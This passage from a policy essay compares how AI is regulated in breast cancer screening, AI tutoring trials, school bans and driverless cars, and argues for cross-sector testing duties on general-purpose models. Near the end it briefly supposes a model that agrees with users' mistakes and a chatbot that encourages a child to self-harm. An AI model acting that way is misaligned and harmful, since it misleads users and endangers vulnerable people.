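*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that were found at screening, was therefore 80.5% with AI (6.4 ÷ 7.95) and 74% without it (5.0 ÷ 6.76). If AI had found the extra cancers but the rate of cancers appearing between screenings had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer appearing later.

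Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding them leads to pointless treatment. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless. Only longer follow-up could show whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

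None of this depended on frontier models. The trial began 19 months before the launch of ChatGPT, and the software uses a convolutional neural network, an older design for recognising images. A slowdown in frontier development since then wouldn't have kept any of these women waiting. Women in other countries are waiting mainly because of regulation, money and law.

### From a good trial to routine use

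The software, Transpara, was approved relatively easily. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that it has FDA approval and the CE mark that medical devices need in Europe, though the AI Act will add its high-risk duties from August 2028. Approval lets a company sell its product, but a clinic still has to want it and someone has to pay for it.

In Sweden the health service employs or pays the radiologists, so it benefits directly when they have less to read. Breast radiologists are also in short supply. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that many Swedish regions have started using AI and that it is easy to adopt, because they only have to connect the software to existing computer systems.

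An American clinic has less to gain. It usually has one radiologist read each mammogram, so sending low-risk images to a single reader saves nothing. Insurers may also refuse to pay separately for AI, because the standard codes doctors use to bill for mammography already include older computer-aided detection, according to AuntMinnie's *Experts call for CPT codes for imaging AI reimbursement*. Insurers must cover the annual screening in full but not the AI reading, so some clinics charge the patient. Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service* reports that one chain, RadNet, first charged $60, later cut the fee to $40, and estimates that about 40% of women accept.

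A payment rule can thus slow adoption even when the medical regulator has approved the product. It can also favour one use of AI over another for reasons unrelated to safety. In January 2026 Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, began paying doctors just over $1,000 for an AI analysis of plaque in the heart's arteries. The analysis was one of only three AI tools with a permanent billing code, according to a news story reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). To speed up the use of AI in mammography, a government could create such a code without changing any safety standard.

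*Bridging Pixels and Practice*, a review of AI in mammography, describes legal responsibility for harm as an open question. Some of the women in the research it covers would hold both the developer and the radiologist accountable. A radiologist who reads alone because the software gave a low score has no second reader to share the blame. If she dismisses a mark that the software flagged and it turns out to be cancer, a lawyer can point to the warning. Fear of being blamed in either case could discourage radiologists from using software that reduces the total number of mistakes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, another review, lists liability among the practical limits on adoption, along with record systems and rules about who reads which scans.

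The same review gives a good reason for going slowly. Software can perform differently with other X-ray machines or groups of patients, so each programme needs to check it locally. Britain is doing this in its EDITH trial, which will include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, says it also aims to compare costs and design a way to monitor the software after a national launch, neither of which the Swedish results can do for Britain. The trial tests AI both before and after a human reading, and the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that a human expert will still look at every image.

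If the Swedish results carried over to Britain, AI would find about 140 more cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Some would have been harmless, but because of the delay, many of the rest will grow until they cause symptoms or the next screening finds them. A second trial is easier to defend in a country whose machines and patients differ from Sweden's than in one where hospitals already work much as they do in Sweden.

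### Three trials of AI tutors

Software that reads mammograms performs nearly the same task in every clinic, but what an AI tutor does depends much more on the teacher and the pupil. This may help explain why three randomised trials reported in 2026 had such different results.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | A US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 48 junior secondary maths classes | Low-scoring pupils from 18 middle schools | Students of 30 instructors |
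| How they used AI | Teachers built it into half of their lessons for eight weeks | Pupils could consult it during daily remedial maths over two years | Students in some sections of a course had access |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | −0.37 |
| New position of a student who would have been at the 50th percentile | 60th | 53rd | 36th |

A standard deviation measures how spread out results are, so researchers can use it as a common unit for effects on different tests. The last row assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

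The Sierra Leone trial used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports that the researchers registered their plan in advance and compared whole classes, 24 with AI and 24 without. They counted every pupil in the AI classes, including those who never used it. The result is statistically significant (*p* = 0.029) but imprecise, because there were only 48 classes. The *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.49, which ranges from almost no gain to an enormous one. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) makes clear that Google was testing its own product and that all 12 schools were in one district. The trial's eight weeks were also too short to show whether the pupils kept what they learned.

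*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo in Tennessee. Khanmigo is an AI tutor built into Khan Academy's online lessons and set to coach pupils without giving them the answers. The pupils gained about as much as others have from Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have added very little. Although 96% of pupils tried it at least once, the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that "most students don't use it" as a good tutor.

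Other American schools have had the same trouble. LA School Report cites a Stanford study in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, though the schools had expected an hour.

The university trial had the worst result. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades. Students may have let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from, but lower grades alone can't show that. Grades also measure something different from the maths scores in the other two trials.

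The trials also differed in country, age group and product, so classroom design alone may not explain their different results. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) isolates design better by varying how pupils practised maths. The most encouraging results on a later test came when the AI was part of a system that made pupils master each kind of problem before moving on, though those gains were only marginally significant. On the present evidence, schools have some reason to try AI in teacher-led lessons, but little reason to rush to give every pupil an account.

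### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States chose blunter policies. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026).

Both policies are defensible. A district that can't tell helpful use from harmful use protects its pupils by banning both, and the Tennessee results suggest that most of them will miss very little. New York also distinguishes by age, which is reasonable because older students may be better at judging when to ask for help. But a ban that covers lessons in which the teacher decides how pupils use the AI prevents the one kind of use that did well in a trial this year. The DMV avoided that problem by banning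 the cars from one type of road and letting them keep driving elsewhere. A school could do the same by banning unsupervised use and allowing a limited number of teacher-led trials.

The district would also learn from such trials when to lift its ban. Gans recommended early, reversible use in education for this reason. A district can partly rely on what others learn, but if every large district waited for the others, nobody would learn much.

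### What regulators could measure and who bore the errors

The three sectors differ in more than the quality of their evidence.

| | Driverless cars | Breast screening | Classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators can measure | Crashes per mile, if the company shares its mileage; near misses within days | Cancers found, at once; cancers missed, within about two years | Test scores, within weeks; lasting knowledge and habits, after years |
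| What they can undo | They can restrict the cars in days, but not undo an injury | A clinic can switch off the software, but a missed cancer keeps growing | A school can withdraw the tutor and help pupils catch up, at some cost |
| Who bears an error | Passengers, and people who never chose to be near the car | Patients | Pupils, who mostly can't choose |

Of the three, cancer screening has the outcomes that are easiest to measure. Screening programmes follow up every woman, so a health service can find out whether the software misses cancers, and a trial can detect a difference before most clinics have bought it. That supports testing first and then adopting quickly. For driverless cars, the important evidence comes from the road, which supports gradual expansion while a regulator monitors each step. Schools have plenty of tests, but these measure what pupils can do now, and a pupil who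 scores well with AI help may have learned less than one who struggled alone.

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. A school can remove an AI tutor in a day, but a twelve-year-old who has spent a year copying answers can't get that year back. She can still catch up, though, while a crash that kills a construction worker can't be undone, so a school has more room to experiment than a freeway authority does.

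The people harmed by errors also differ in how they can protect themselves. A woman can opt out of the British trial, and a passenger can call a human taxi. A worker in a closed lane has no say in whether driverless cars come near him, and Waymo's customers have no particular reason to demand that it protect him. The case for a permit is strongest there, because neither the buyer nor the seller bears all the harm from a mistake. Pupils fall in between, since parents and teachers can speak for them but each pupil usually has to accept her school's policy.

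A single national pace for AI adoption would ignore these differences. In late 2026, the best pace was probably fast for AI in mammography where two radiologists read every image, fairly fast for Waymo on city streets, and slow for driverless cars on freeways and for unsupervised AI tutors.

### Gaps, overlaps and models that cross sectors

Those speeds seem to call for separate sector rules, but a sector rule covers only what regulators expected. Under California's 2018 rules, companies had to report crashes to the DMV during testing but not once they had a deployment permit. The DMV learned about stalled taxis from social media and the news. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. Companies now have to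 answer such calls within 30 seconds.

The April 2026 rules fixed many of these faults but left others. Police can give a driverless car's manufacturer a notice for breaking a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty. Companies must report sudden braking by cars with a testing permit but not by those already in service, even though rear-end collisions make up a large share of driverless-car crashes. Some other AI tools need no regulator's approval before they are used. No American agency has to approve an AI tutor before a school buys it, and hospitals were using Epic's sepsis tool before anyone had published an independent test of it.

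Overlapping authority causes the opposite problem, because one agency can allow more deployment just before another restricts it. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the utilities commission to refuse Waymo's request to operate commercially across the city, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic. In August the commission approved expansion for both Waymo and Cruise. Within days the DMV asked Cruise to take half of its cars off the road.

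General-purpose models are the most serious difficulty for regulation by sector. Gemini, which coaches pupils in Sierra Leone, can also answer a patient's questions about her mammogram or write software for a bank. If it tended to agree with users' mistakes, regulators of schools, medicine and finance might each have to discover the fault separately. A ban in New York's schools doesn't cover what pupils use on their phones at home. No sector's rules applied to the Hugging Face hack, which came from a developer's own test.

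A defender of sector rules can answer some of this by pointing out what testing the model alone would miss. Tennessee's schools could not have learned from a benchmark that their pupils would ignore the tutor after most of their mistakes. An examiner who certified Waymo's software once, for all roads, would have had to choose between the city and the freeway. The people who know about construction zones, X-ray machines and remedial maths work in those sectors, and a central AI regulator would have to hire them or do without their knowledge.

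Gaps and overlaps are also easier to fix than a rule that ignores the differences between uses. California closed one gap by requiring crash reports from every permit holder. It now collects mileage too, which should eventually let researchers include companies other than Waymo in their comparisons. The two agencies could keep separate permits but agree that neither will approve an expansion while the other is investigating. Not every sector needs its own rule. Acemoglu and Lensman's result on a common tax suggests that a government can rely on one general measure where companies already bear enough of the harm they cause, and keep detailed rules for settings where they don't, such as freeways.

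Regulating by sector fails for faults that are present wherever a model is used. If a chatbot encourages a child to harm herself, it doesn't matter whether she is using it for homework or for company, and a rule for schools would cover only some of her conversations. Developers need a duty that applies across sectors to test for such faults before release and report them afterwards. Sector regulators can then concentrate on what varies by setting, such as who checks the output and what happens when it is wrong.
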